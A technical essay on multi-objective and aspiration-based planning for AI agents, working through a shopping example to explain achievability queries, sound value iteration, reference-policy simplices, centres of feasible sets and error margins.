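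The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a given list add up to a given total. For example, the numbers could be 3, 5 and 8 and the total 9. An agent then enters one of three shops at random, with probabilities 3/16, 5/16 and 8/16, and buys either an apple or a pear there. The user wants an apple with probability at least 9/16 and a pear with probability at least 7/16. A pure policy fixes the shops in which the agent buys apples, so it succeeds only if the numbers for those shops add up to 9, which is impossible here. A randomizing agent can succeed by buying an apple with probability 9/16 in every shop.

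Memory doesn't help in this example, since each shop can be reached in only one way. In other processes, memory can replace randomization, because the agent can base its choices on past random events. But Delgrange and colleagues note that a pure policy may then require an arbitrarily large memory.

Their algorithm adds a binary variable b(s,a) for each state and action. Exactly one of these variables equals 1 in each state, and the visit count x(s,a) must be zero wherever b(s,a) is. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which can take exponential time to solve, though commercial solvers often handle such programs well. The team approximated the Pareto fronts of pure memoryless policies for 13 benchmarks, including models with tens of thousands of states. Many of their models had more than 10^10,000 pure memoryless policies.

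### Average spending and the chance of overspending

The policy that averages four apples for two euros spends four euros on one trip in three. Suppose the user also wants the agent to spend more than two euros on at most a quarter of its trips. The agent can then buy a large pack on at most a quarter of its trips, so its best plan is to buy one that often and to walk and buy a small pack on the other trips. This averages 3.75 apples, which is less than four, so the new query is infeasible.

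In this case, the agent exceeds the limit exactly when it buys a large pack, so a 0-or-1 metric for that purchase is enough. With a limit of one euro, the effect of buying a small pack depends on whether the agent has already paid the bus fare, so the planner has to record this in the state or in the policy's memory. In general, a planner that tracks n metrics in whole units up to a limit B may need (B + 2)ⁿ copies of each state, one for each combination of totals, where each total is either a whole number from 0 to B or "above B". Adding one digit to B can multiply this number by about 10ⁿ, whereas a bound on the average adds only one constraint.

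### Support in PRISM and Storm

Forejt and colleagues added their algorithms to PRISM, a widely used model checker. Their implementation answers achievability and numerical queries and draws Pareto curves for two or three objectives. Storm, a newer open-source model checker, accepts properties in PRISM's notation and has a `multi(...)` operator for queries with several objectives. Delgrange and colleagues implemented their search for pure policies in Storm.

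*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the operator on a children's game where players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The full model has about 22,500 states. The players can win with a probability of at most 0.6314, and they can make the game last at most 22.34 rounds on average. The example is a numerical query for the longest average game among policies that win at least 60 per cent of the time. The answer is below 22.34 because the longest games come from policies that win less often. Volk and colleagues warn that Storm can't extract a policy for every type of property, which matters if an agent has to act on the answer.

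Storm also accepts models whose transition probabilities lie within known intervals. In the orchard game, when each face of the die may have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, the maximum probability of winning is 0.4315 in the worst case and 0.7961 in the best case. A user who wants a 60 per cent chance of winning therefore can't rely on the exact model's answer unless the die is close to fair.

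Other recent work extends multi-objective queries to new settings. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) covers programs that make random choices. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) samples policies and uses simulation. Sampling can find a policy that meets the bounds, up to statistical error, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

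### When value iteration stops too early

In an acyclic process, value iteration reaches the exact answer after finitely many rounds, apart from rounding errors. With loops, it only approaches the answer, so the planner has to decide when to stop. Forejt and colleagues stop when no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶ in a round. They report that smaller thresholds gave very similar results on their benchmarks, but a small change in one round does not guarantee that the values are close to the exact answer.

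Suppose an agent searches an orchard until it finds the last apple. Each search costs 0.0001 euros and succeeds with probability 0.0001, so on average the agent gets one apple for one euro. Starting from zero, value iteration estimates both averages as 1 − 0.9999ⁿ after n rounds. If it stops once the estimates change by at most 10⁻⁶ per round, it runs for about 46,000 rounds and returns estimates of 0.99, an error about 10,000 times the threshold. A planner using these estimates would wrongly reject a target of at least 0.995 apples and wrongly accept a budget of at most 0.995 euros. If each search cost 0.000001 euros and succeeded with probability 0.000001, value iteration would stop after one round and estimate 0.000001 apples.

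Sound variants of value iteration stop only when the error is provably small. Interval iteration computes a lower and an upper bound and stops when they are close enough. If the upper bound starts at 2 in the orchard example, it is 1 + 0.9999ⁿ after n rounds, and the two bounds come within 10⁻⁶ of each other after about 145,000 rounds. An extra option to wait without penalty would keep the upper bound at 2 forever, because waiting always appears to preserve the chance of two apples. The planner therefore first has to merge groups of states in which the agent can stay indefinitely.

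Sound value iteration, a second method, also tracks the probability that the task is still running. After one search, the agent has 0.0001 apples on average and is back where it started with probability 0.9999. The true value v therefore satisfies v = 0.0001 + 0.9999v, which gives v = 1 after one round. In a process with several states, the same calculation gives bounds instead of the exact value.

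Optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and tests it with another update. In the orchard example, the update changes a guess u to u + 0.0001(1 − u). This raises a guess of 0.991, so the method has to continue, but it lowers any guess above 1, which shows that the guess is a valid upper bound. Storm offers this method alongside ordinary value iteration and policy iteration.

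Volk and colleagues show that in the orchard game, loosening Storm's precision from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 lowers the computed maximum winning probability from 0.6314 to 0.5815. The error is within the requested 0.1, but a user checking whether a 60 per cent chance of winning is achievable would wrongly conclude that it is not.

The planner should reject a target only if a proven upper bound on the best score is below the target's score, and accept it only if the proven bounds on the mixture's averages meet every requirement. Otherwise, it has to compute more precisely. For a target of four apples for 1.5 euros, a rough calculation is enough, because the best achievable value of apples minus euros is 0.5 below the target's. But four apples for two euros is exactly on the boundary of the feasible set, so bounds that aren't exact may never show whether it is achievable. The planner can then solve the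 linear program in exact fractions, or the user can allow 2.01 euros.

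## Approximating the feasible set with a few reference policies

An achievability query only concerns the start of a task, but an agent that adjusts its target along the way also has to know what it can still achieve from every later state and after every action. The backward recursion computes these sets exactly, but the resulting polytopes can have too many corners to store. In the version of their paper corrected in February 2025, Dima and colleagues replace each polytope with a simplex inside it. A simplex in d dimensions is the convex hull of d + 1 points, so it is a segment for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three.

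To construct the simplices, the planner picks d + 1 pure policies π₁, …, π_{d+1}, the reference policies. It computes the expected future return V^{πᵢ}(s) of each one from every state s. It also computes Q^{πᵢ}(s,a), the expected return of an agent that takes action a in s and follows πᵢ afterwards. The reference simplices are

V^R(s) = conv{V^{π₁}(s), …, V^{π_{d+1}}(s)},

Q^R(s,a) = conv{Q^{π₁}(s,a), …, Q^{π_{d+1}}(s,a)}.

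In the shopping task, suppose the planner picks three policies: walk and buy a small pack, walk and buy a large pack, and take the bus but buy nothing. The corners of the simplices are then:

| Simplex | Walk, small pack | Walk, large pack | Bus, leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | (3, 1) | (6, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Home, after choosing to stay | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Home, after choosing to walk | (3, 1) | (6, 4) | (0, 0) |
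| Home, after choosing the bus | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Home | (3, 1) | (6, 4) | (0, 1) |

All of these except the last equal the true feasible sets. The triangle for home has an area of 4.5, which is 60 per cent of the pentagon's area.

Evaluating each policy takes one backward pass, so the work grows linearly with the number of possible transitions. With d metrics, each simplex needs d(d + 1) numbers. In the earlier example of twenty shops, the simplex has 21 corners instead of 1,048,576. With a single metric, the approximation is exact, because the feasible set is an interval and the minimizing and maximizing policies give its two ends.

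### Why the agent can rely on the simplices

The simplices have three properties that the agent needs when it passes its target along:

1. V^R(s) ⊆ V(s) and Q^R(s,a) ⊆ Q(s,a).
2. V^R(s) ⊆ conv ⋃ₐ Q^R(s,a).
3. Q^R(s,a) ⊆ Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + V^R(s′)).

The first holds because every corner is the expected return of a policy and the feasible sets are convex. The second holds because πᵢ takes the action πᵢ(s) in state s, so its return V^{πᵢ}(s) equals Q^{πᵢ}(s, πᵢ(s)), which is a corner of that action's simplex.

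For the third, take any point of Q^R(s,a) and write it as a weighted average of the corners, with weights λᵢ. The ordinary Bellman equation for each policy gives

Σᵢ λᵢ Q^{πᵢ}(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + Σᵢ λᵢ V^{πᵢ}(s′)).

The inner sum is a point of V^R(s′), which completes the proof.

By the second property, an agent with a target in V^R(s) can meet it by randomizing between actions and giving each action a target inside that action's simplex. By the third, the agent can turn an action's target into targets for the next states, each inside that state's simplex. An agent that starts with a target in V^R(s₀) can therefore repeat these two steps until the task ends, if the planner has evaluated the reference policies correctly.

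The exact feasible sets satisfy the second and third relations with equality, but the simplices usually don't. A forum post from the SatisfIA project, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, describes an action's simplex as the mixture of the next states' simplices, weighted by the transition probabilities. This is correct for the corners, but mixing two whole triangles can give a hexagon, which is larger than the action's simplex.

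V^R(s) need not contain Q^R(s,a) for every action a, although the true V(s) contains every Q(s,a). For example, staying at home returns (0,0), which lies outside the triangle for home. The agent can still stay at home some of the time. It can average four apples for 2.5 euros by staying with probability 1/4, walking to buy a small pack with probability 1/6, and walking to buy a large one otherwise.

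### What the missing region costs

The triangle for home leaves out two pieces of the pentagon, each with an area of 1.5. One lies below the side from (0,1) to (3,1) and contains every feasible return that costs less than one euro. An agent with these reference policies would treat one apple for half a euro as out of reach, although it can achieve that target. The other piece lies above the side from (0,1) to (6,4).

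If the planner replaces the third policy with buying nothing, the corners are (0,0), (3,1) and (6,4). This triangle has an area of 3, or 40 per cent of the pentagon's area. Which triangle is better depends on the target. This one contains one apple for half a euro, but not four apples for three euros, which lies on the edge of the larger triangle.

No triangle inside the pentagon covers more than 60 per cent of it. With more metrics, the share can be much smaller. If the twenty-shop example had three shops, the feasible set would be a cube and the best reference simplex would cover a third of it. With seven shops, the best simplex would cover 0.6 per cent.

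For a single goal, these percentages make the problem look worse than it is. By Carathéodory's theorem, the planner can always find reference policies for a target it already knows, and it can choose new ones when the goal changes. But the policies stay the same during a task, so at later states the agent may ignore options that would still meet its target. This leaves it less freedom to choose actions for safety or other reasons.

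As with pruning, the agent may reject a feasible goal, but with correctly evaluated policies it never accepts an infeasible one.

### Searching for suitable policies

Dima and colleagues first look for a point x that lies in both the aspiration set and the feasible set. They suggest binary search for this, and the linear program for achievability queries also works. They then build policies one at a time until x lies in the hull of their returns. Starting from an arbitrary direction y₁, round k has four steps:

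1. Build a pure policy πₖ backwards from the end of the task. In each state, choose the action for which the vector z(s,a), defined below, has the smallest angle with yₖ.
2. Compute the policy's return vₖ from the initial state.
3. If there are at least d + 1 returns, use a linear program to check whether x lies in their hull. If so, the program also identifies d + 1 returns whose hull contains x, and the search stops.
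4. Otherwise, let eₖ be the unit vector from vₖ towards x, and let the next direction yₖ₊₁ be the average of e₁, …, eₖ.

The vector in the first step is

z(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − ℓ(s)/(ρ(s) + ℓ(s)) · x,

where π is the policy under construction, ρ(s) is the smallest number of steps from the start to s, and ℓ(s) is the largest number of steps that can still follow. The planner compares what the agent can still collect with the share of the target that corresponds to the remaining time. In the shopping task, it subtracts all of x at home and half of x at the market.

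For the target x = (4, 2.5) and a first direction towards more apples, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Direction (apples, euros) | Choice at the market | Choice at home | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | small pack | walk | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.83) | large pack | walk | (6, 4) |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12) | leave | bus | (0, 1) |

The target is 1/3 of the first return plus 1/2 of the second plus 1/6 of the third, so the search stops with the 60 per cent triangle.

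The first round also shows a weakness of the method. Angles don't obey a Bellman equation, so the best choice at each later state need not give the best angle at the start. The planner was searching for a return with more apples than the target, which walking to buy a large pack would have provided. But at the market, a small pack is closer to the desired direction, since it exceeds half the target by one apple and costs a quarter of a euro less. The planner therefore chose the small pack and ended up with fewer apples than the target.

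Here, the next round corrected the mistake, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose the agent first takes a step that changes nothing and then chooses between the returns (3,0), (10,1) and (10,−1). The target (5,0) is feasible, because the agent can choose the first option with probability 5/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. But when the planner compares the options, it subtracts only (2.5,0), so all three appear to overshoot the target in nearly the same direction. If it finds (3,0) first, every later direction is (1,0), and it finds (3,0) each time. If it finds one of the other returns first, every later direction points towards lower values of the first metric, and it never finds (3,0). The search therefore never ends, whatever the first direction.

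Dima and colleagues argue that their choice of directions prevents the search from finding the same return twice in a row, but this example is an exception. They don't claim to have proved that the search finishes within any particular number of rounds.

For a known model, a planner can also find reference policies in polynomial time using linear programming. The linear program for achievability queries gives the visit counts of a policy whose expected return is some x in the aspiration set. The planner then repeatedly picks a pure policy that uses only actions with positive counts, and subtracts the largest multiple of its occupancy measure that leaves no count negative. Each round reduces at least one positive count to zero, so the planner splits the original policy into pure ones in at most as many rounds as there are state-action pairs. A second linear program selects at most d + 1 of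 these pure policies whose returns have a convex hull containing x. If it selects fewer than d + 1, the planner can add any other policies to complete the set.

Neither method is designed to find a large simplex. For the target (4, 2.5), the linear program might return the policy that always walks and then buys a large pack, buys a small one or leaves, and splitting it gives the 40 per cent triangle.

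### How many rounds the search takes

Dima and colleagues tested their search on random environments shaped like binary trees. Each task lasted ten steps. Each state had two actions, and each action had two possible next states, giving 4¹⁰, or about a million, final states. They drew the transition probabilities at random and drew the change in each metric at every step uniformly between 0 and 1. The target was 5 on every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from 1 to 8, and the average number of rounds was always below 2d + 1. They conjecture that the number of rounds also grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved random environments.

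The figure 2d + 1 is the average number of rounds that the search would take if each return lay in an independent random direction from x, with all directions equally likely. It follows from a theorem by Wendel. The target x lies outside the hull of N returns when all of them are on the same side of some hyperplane through x. Wendel showed that this happens with probability

f(N) = 2^(1−N) · Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N−1, i),

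where C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N − 1.

Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, explain the proof. Each return lies on a line through x. If it is equally likely to be on either side of x, there are 2^N equally likely ways to place the N returns on their lines. The N hyperplanes through x perpendicular to these lines cut space into regions, and each region corresponds to one placement in which all returns lie on the same side of some hyperplane through x. The probability f(N) of such a placement is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^N. With two metrics, the hyperplanes are N lines through a point, which cut the plane into 2N regions, so f(N) = N/2^(N−1). The probability that the search is unfinished is 3/4 after three draws, 1/2 after four, and 5/16 after five. Adding up these probabilities for every number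 of draws from zero gives an average of five draws.

For any d, f(N) is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The number of draws therefore has the same distribution as one plus the number of tosses needed to get d heads, so its mean is 2d + 1.

Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, prove that if x never lies in the hull of only d draws, no distribution of independent draws succeeds sooner than Wendel's formula allows. Under this condition, independent sampling needs at least 2d + 1 draws on average, so a lower average suggests that choosing the directions helps.

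Sampling takes longer when x is off-centre. Hayakawa and colleagues measure this with the Tukey depth α of x, the smallest probability that a draw falls in a half-space containing x. They show that the number of draws needed for an even chance of success lies between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α. With two metrics (d = 2) and α = 0.01, this is 50 to 700 draws, compared with four in the symmetric case. In the shopping task, only the policy of walking to buy a large pack averages more than three apples, so any hull that contains (4, 2.5) must include it. Finding that policy by drawing at random from the nine pure policies takes nine draws on average, while the directed search needed three rounds in total.

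Dima and colleagues consider their trees a kind of worst case, because with only two actions per state the planner can't follow the desired direction closely. In other respects, the test was easy. Ten steps adding 0.5 each on average give exactly the target, so the target was near the centre of what the agent could achieve. The metrics also grew at the same average rate throughout the task, so subtracting a share of x in proportion to time was a good guess. The experiment doesn't show how the search performs for targets near the boundary, or for tasks where most of the return comes in a few steps.

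If the conjecture holds more widely, it could also matter for reinforcement learning, where the agent would learn each reference policy from experience. Dima and colleagues say this would take on the order of d learning passes, whereas the algorithm of Miryoosefi and colleagues appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² passes for an error below ε. Their preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest that learning the reference policies is workable.

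### Flat simplices

The search checks only that x lies in the simplex at the start, so simplices at later states can be much smaller than they need to be. Suppose the reference policies are to walk and buy a small pack, walk and buy a large pack, and take the bus and buy a large pack. At home, they span a triangle with an area of 3. At the market, the last two policies both buy a large pack, so the simplex is only the segment from (3,1) to (6,4). An agent at the market would treat an average of four apples for 2.5 euros as infeasible, although it could achieve this by sometimes leaving without buying anything.

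The three inclusions still hold for flat simplices, since the proof doesn't need the corners to be distinct. But an aspiration set that is wide in every direction can't fit into a flat simplex. The tracing map, which carries targets from an action's simplex to the next state's, is also only guaranteed to exist if the action's simplex isn't flat. Some flat simplices are unavoidable. For example, when an action ends the task with a fixed result, its true feasible set is a single point.

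The simplex can also be flat at the start. If the target is (2,1) and the first direction is towards more apples, the search finds (3,1) and then (0,1). The target lies on the segment between them, so the two unit vectors cancel and the third direction is zero. Every action then ties, and whether the three returns form a triangle depends on how the planner breaks ties. Even if they do, the target lies on one side of the triangle, which leaves no room around the target beyond that side.

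### Extreme and moderate policies

*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* proposes reference policies that each maximize a weighted sum of the metrics, using weight vectors whose directions surround the origin. In the shopping task, the vectors (1,−2), (1,2) and (−2,1) give the 60 per cent triangle. Replacing (−2,1) with (−2,−1) gives the 40 per cent triangle. Such policies attain corners of the feasible set, so their simplices tend to be large, but these simplices may not contain a given target.

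A large simplex is not always desirable for an agent meant to avoid extremes. If the agent's target is the corner (6,4), it has to buy a large pack on every trip, as an apple-maximizer would. The planner can prevent this by using a more moderate reference policy, such as walking to the market and buying a small or a large pack with equal probability. This policy returns (4.5, 2.5). The inclusions also hold for randomized memoryless policies, because V^π(s) is then an average of the returns Q^π(s,a).

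Replacing (6,4) with (4.5, 2.5) in the first triangle halves its area to 2.25, or 30 per cent of the pentagon's area. Every target in the new triangle has an average of at most 4.5 apples, but the target (4, 2.5) is now outside. Because the limit applies only to the average, the agent may still buy a large pack on some trips.

### Euros or cents

Once the reference policies are fixed, changing the units of the metrics doesn't affect which targets lie inside a simplex or what share of the feasible set it covers. For example, changing from euros to cents stretches every simplex and every feasible set by the same factor, so the triangle still covers 60 per cent of the pentagon. Dima and colleagues note that this holds for all affine changes of the metrics, which include shifts, changes of units and replacing metrics with independent combinations.

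The search for reference policies is different because it uses angles, which rotations and reflections preserve but stretching only one metric can change. Suppose the target is 3.5 apples for 2.5 euros and the first direction is towards more spending. If the planner counts in euros, it finds (3,3), (3,1) and (6,4), and stops after three rounds. If it counts in cents, differences in spending mostly determine the angles, so it finds (0,0) instead of (3,1) in the second round and needs four rounds. It may also end up with a different triangle, since the target also lies in the hull of (0,0), (3,3) and (6,4).

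A planner can make the result independent of units by first dividing each metric by its feasible range at the start of the task. This requires solving two ordinary planning problems per metric, one for its highest average and one for its lowest. The result still depends on how the user combines metrics. For example, tracking apples and euros can lead to different reference policies than tracking apples and the difference between apples and euros.

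## Where to place the aspiration set inside the feasible set

Users often have some freedom in choosing the target. A household that is happy with anything from two to five apples can ask for an average close to the maximum or well below it, and can state its goal as a point or a set. A target away from the boundary of the feasible set gives the agent more policies to choose from and is more likely to remain achievable if the planner's model is slightly wrong.

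### Room to choose a policy

At the corner (3,1), the agent has to walk and buy a small pack on every trip, whereas a two-dimensional family of occupancy measures achieves (3,2). The family grows gradually between these points. If the agent must average three apples for 1 + δ euros, with δ between 0 and 1, the flow constraints let it walk on any fraction of its trips from 1 − δ/2 to 1, and take the bus on any of the remaining trips. It therefore has to walk on at least 95 per cent of its trips at (3, 1.1) and at least half at (3,2). The family is a triangle whose area is proportional to δ², so it is a hundred times larger at (3,2) than at (3, 1.1).

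The family is largest at 1.5 apples for one euro, where its area is twice that at (3,2) and the agent can walk for anywhere from a quarter to all of its trips.

This freedom also lets a planner avoid the least trusted parts of its model. To average three apples for three euros, the agent must take the bus every time, but for (3,2) it can always walk and buy a large pack half the time.

### Points and intervals

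Heitzig's team compares goals by the volume of the set of policies that fulfil them. In an n-dimensional policy space, the policies that fulfil a maximization goal typically form a set of much lower dimension. The policies that average exactly three apples form a set of n − 1 dimensions, which still has zero volume. The policies that average between 2.5 and 3.5 apples form a set with all n dimensions and positive volume, because expected returns change continuously with the policy. If a policy averages three apples, every policy close enough to it averages between 2.5 and 3.5.

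With several metrics, the aspiration set needs some width in every direction and must overlap the interior of the feasible set. In the shopping task, 16 per cent of the occupancy polytope's volume gives averages within half an apple and half a euro of (3,2). The first section's order for exactly ten fruits is flat because it fixes the sum of oranges and apples, so the policies that fulfil it have zero volume. Accepting between 9.5 and 10.5 fruits would give them positive volume.

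The team worries that hitting an exact value takes a very precise policy, and that such policies may be dangerous. These policies have zero volume in the occupancy polytope, but that is weak evidence of danger. In a task whose polytope has 400 dimensions, fixing the value of one metric still leaves 399 dimensions in which policies can vary. An interval has a more practical benefit, which is that small errors in the action probabilities no longer cause the agent to miss its goal.

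### A margin for errors in the estimate

A planner that works with an estimate V̂ of the true feasible set V can avoid infeasible points by staying far enough inside V̂. If every point of V̂ lies within a distance ε of some point of V, then any point x whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in V̂ belongs to V.

To prove this, suppose x is not in V. Since V is closed and convex, there is a unit vector u with u·v < u·x for every v in V. The point y = x + εu lies in the ball, and therefore in V̂. But for every v in V,

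‖y − v‖ ≥ u·(y − v) = ε + u·(x − v) > ε.

So y is in V̂ but more than ε away from every point of V, which contradicts the assumption.

If every point of an aspiration set is at least ε inside V̂, the whole set is feasible. The proof requires V to be convex, so it does not cover agents restricted to pure policies. For example, if such an agent can achieve only 0 or 10 apples and the planner's estimate is the interval [0, 10], then ε = 5. The value 5 lies 5 inside the estimate, but no pure policy achieves it.

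Suppose the planner believes that the bus reaches the market half the time, but the true probability is 0.4. The corner (3,3) of the estimated pentagon is then about 0.16 from the true feasible set, and no other point of the pentagon is further away. The planner would wrongly accept a target averaging three apples for 2.9 euros, since the agent can spend at most 2.83 euros on average for that many apples. A target of three apples for 2.75 euros lies about 0.21 inside the pentagon's boundary and is feasible.

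In practice, V is unknown, so the planner needs an upper bound on ε. It can get one by bounding the error in the expected return of every pure policy, because mixing policies can't increase the largest error. This bound can be very conservative. In the bus example, the expected return of taking the bus to buy a large pack is off by 0.72, more than four times the distance between the two sets.

A margin guarantees only that some policy achieves the target, and the planner may still pick one that misses it. If the planner tries to reach (3,2) by tossing a coin between walking for a small pack and taking the bus for a large one, the agent averages 2.7 apples for 1.8 euros. To tolerate such misses, the user must also accept averages around the target.

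### Four ways to define the centre

The safest-looking target is somewhere in the middle. With one metric, this is the midpoint of the feasible interval, but with several metrics there are different definitions. For the aspiration sets that their algorithm moves around, Dima and colleagues use the average of the corners and note that other standard centres would also work. The earlier sketch in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* uses the centre of mass, or centroid. For a simplex these two are the same point, but for the pentagon they differ:

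| Centre | Definition | Location (apples, euros) | Distance to the nearest side | Size of the policy family, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex average | mean of the corners | (2.4, 1.8) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Centroid | centre of mass | (2.6, 1.87) | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Chebyshev centre | centre of the largest circle that fits inside | (2.56, 1.72) | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Analytic centre | point with the largest product of slacks | (3, 2) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

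The Chebyshev centre has the largest margin by definition, and a planner can find it with one linear program. Skaf (2005), in example code for a convex optimization textbook, maximizes the radius r subject to uᵢ·x + r‖uᵢ‖ ≤ bᵢ for every inequality uᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ that defines the polytope.

The slack of the inequality uᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ is bᵢ − uᵢ·x. At (3,2), the five slacks are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. No other point of the pentagon gives a larger product of slacks, so (3,2) is the analytic centre. *Centers of polyhedra (fig. 8.5-8.7)*, an example from the optimization library CVXOPT, finds the analytic centre by minimizing minus the sum of the logarithms of the slacks, which is a convex problem.

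The vertex average is the easiest to compute, but a tiny change in the feasible set can move it a lot. Suppose the market also sells six apples for 3.99 euros. The pentagon gains a sixth corner right next to (6,4), and the vertex average moves from (2.4, 1.8) to (3, 2.17). The analytic centre also shifts noticeably, because the new corner adds an inequality. The centroid and the Chebyshev centre barely move, but the centroid is hard to compute when there are many metrics.

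### Margins in euros and cents

The Chebyshev centre depends on the units. If the planner counts spending in cents instead of euros, a distance of 1 means one apple or one cent. The largest circle in these units is three apples wide but only three cents high, so it fits best where the pentagon is widest, and its centre moves to about 1.5 apples and one euro of spending. Measured in apples and euros, the new centre is only 0.47 from the boundary, compared with 0.82 for the original.

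The other three centres represent the same outcome whatever the units. So does the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set, as the lecture slides *Geometric problems* point out. According to the slides, this ellipsoid always covers the set when enlarged by a factor equal to the number of dimensions. With two metrics, the ellipse therefore covers at least a quarter of the feasible set's area.

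Changing units also changes how large an error a margin protects against. A margin of 0.5 allows for an error of half a euro if the planner counts in euros, but only half a cent if it counts in cents. The planner can remove this dependence on units by dividing each metric by the error it expects in that metric. If it expects typical errors of 0.2 apples and 0.5 euros, a distance of 1 along either axis then represents a typical error in that metric. The margin proof still holds if the planner also measures ε in the new units.

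### How large to make the set

The largest aspiration set with a given margin consists of all points in the feasible set that are at least that far from its boundary. In the shopping task, a margin of 0.25 leaves 55 per cent of the pentagon's area, and a margin of 0.5 leaves 21 per cent. A margin of 0.82 leaves only the Chebyshev centre.

Shrinking the whole feasible set towards a centre is simpler. If the centre is at a distance r from the boundary and the planner scales the set by a factor t, every point of the scaled set has a margin of at least (1 − t)r, because the feasible set is convex. Scaling the pentagon by one half around its Chebyshev centre gives a margin of 0.41 and keeps a quarter of the area. With ten metrics, the same factor keeps about a thousandth of the volume.

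The size of the aspiration set affects how much freedom the agent has now and later, as well as how well it is protected against errors. Dima and colleagues note that large sets preserve a wider range of acceptable behaviour for later steps. Sets somewhat smaller than the feasible sets give the agent more choice in its next action, because the mixture of its possible next targets has to fit inside the current aspiration set. Their algorithm remains correct even if the sets shrink to single points, so the planner can choose how to balance freedom now against freedom later.

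The user's needs limit both the size and the position of the aspiration set. A household that wants at least four apples for at most three euros can't use any of the four centres in the table. The averages that are both feasible and acceptable to the household form a triangle with corners (4,2), (5,3) and (4,3). The planner can add the user's bounds to the linear program for the Chebyshev centre, which then returns 4.29 apples for 2.71 euros with a margin of 0.29. This margin applies to the user's limits as well as to the boundary of the feasible set, so a policy whose true return is up to 0.29 away from the planned one still satisfies the household.

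### Goals that reach the boundary

A satisficing goal such as "at least four apples" always reaches the boundary of the feasible set, because it includes the maximum. It still leaves the agent plenty of policies, and it can be met despite moderate errors in the estimated maximum. If the true maximum is an average of 5.5 apples, the agent can still average anywhere from 4 to 5.5. But the maximizing policy also fulfils such a goal, which is why *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from Heitzig's project, starts from goals that fix the expected total exactly.

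Goals that intersect the feasible set only at its boundary are much more fragile. For example, the only way to get at least four apples for at most two euros is to average exactly (4,2). If the large pack costs one cent more than the planner thought, no policy meets the goal.

An aspiration level just above the maximum can also disrupt an agent's learning by trial and error. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses a rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. The rule multiplies each option's share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall relative to the aspiration level. Suppose two options succeed 40 and 60 per cent of the time. With a level of 50 per cent, only the better option has a surplus, and its value rises as its share of trials grows, so the agent settles on it. With a level of 70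 per cent, both options have a shortfall, and each option's value falls as its share grows. The two values balance when the agent spends a quarter of its trials on the worse option, so it never settles. In the paper's simulations, adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced the losses.

### Moderate averages from extreme behaviour

SatisfIA claims that aspirations make extreme actions less likely, but placing the target well inside the feasible set isn't enough to achieve this. An agent with a single metric can reach any feasible average by maximizing with some probability and minimizing otherwise. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate. It might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average temperature. Randomizing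 at every step instead of once might avoid extreme totals, but every action would still be extreme.

The average may not resemble a typical run. In a game from *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent starts with 100, and its expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per round if it stakes everything. A coin toss that adds 50 per cent to the stake or removes 40 per cent gives this expected growth. After two rounds of such tosses, the average is about 110, but three of the four possible sequences end below 100. In a longer simulation of ten agents that staked everything, all ended close to zero. An agent with the modest goal of averaging 110 after two rounds could therefore leave its user with a loss three times out of four.

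An average does limit how often extremes can occur. The agent never brings home a negative number of apples, so if it averages three, it buys a large pack on at most half its trips, whereas the target (6,4) would require one on every trip. But this limit is weak when the extremes are far from the average. An agent that can buy a thousand apples can do so on one trip in a hundred and still average ten.

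The same example shows that the centre of the feasible set need not be a moderate goal. For an agent that can buy anything from zero to a thousand apples, the midpoint is 500, and it rises as the agent becomes more capable. The household in *Aspiration-based designs 2* instead sets its target by need. It eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so it asks for 26 minus its current stock. After the user has decided how much is enough, the planner checks the target's distance from the boundary.

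### Fourteen apples in seven days

Reducing the variance of the total would rule out the coin toss between extremes, but an agent can still take extreme actions on the way to a fixed, moderate total. In an example from Heitzig's team, an agent has seven days to increase its stock by fourteen apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. Nothing is random, and the feasible totals range from −42 to 42, so fourteen is well inside the range. The agent could reach it by harvesting two apples a day.

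The team first tried a criterion that favors actions that keep the remaining target close to the middle of what the agent can still achieve. If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, its final total can lie between a − 36 and a + 36. The midpoint is a, and the available value closest to the target of fourteen is six, so the agent harvests six apples. It harvests six more on the second day for the same reason, takes the last two on the third day, and then rests. The criterion favors harvesting early because this brings the remaining target close to zero, the middle of the agent's future range.

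Keeping each day's change small has the opposite effect. The agent does nothing for four days, because it can still harvest fourteen apples in time. On the fifth day it has to harvest two, and on each of the last two days it harvests six.

Adding the two criteria together doesn't solve the problem. The agent still harvests six apples on the first day, then four, two and one, and picks the last apple at a random later time.

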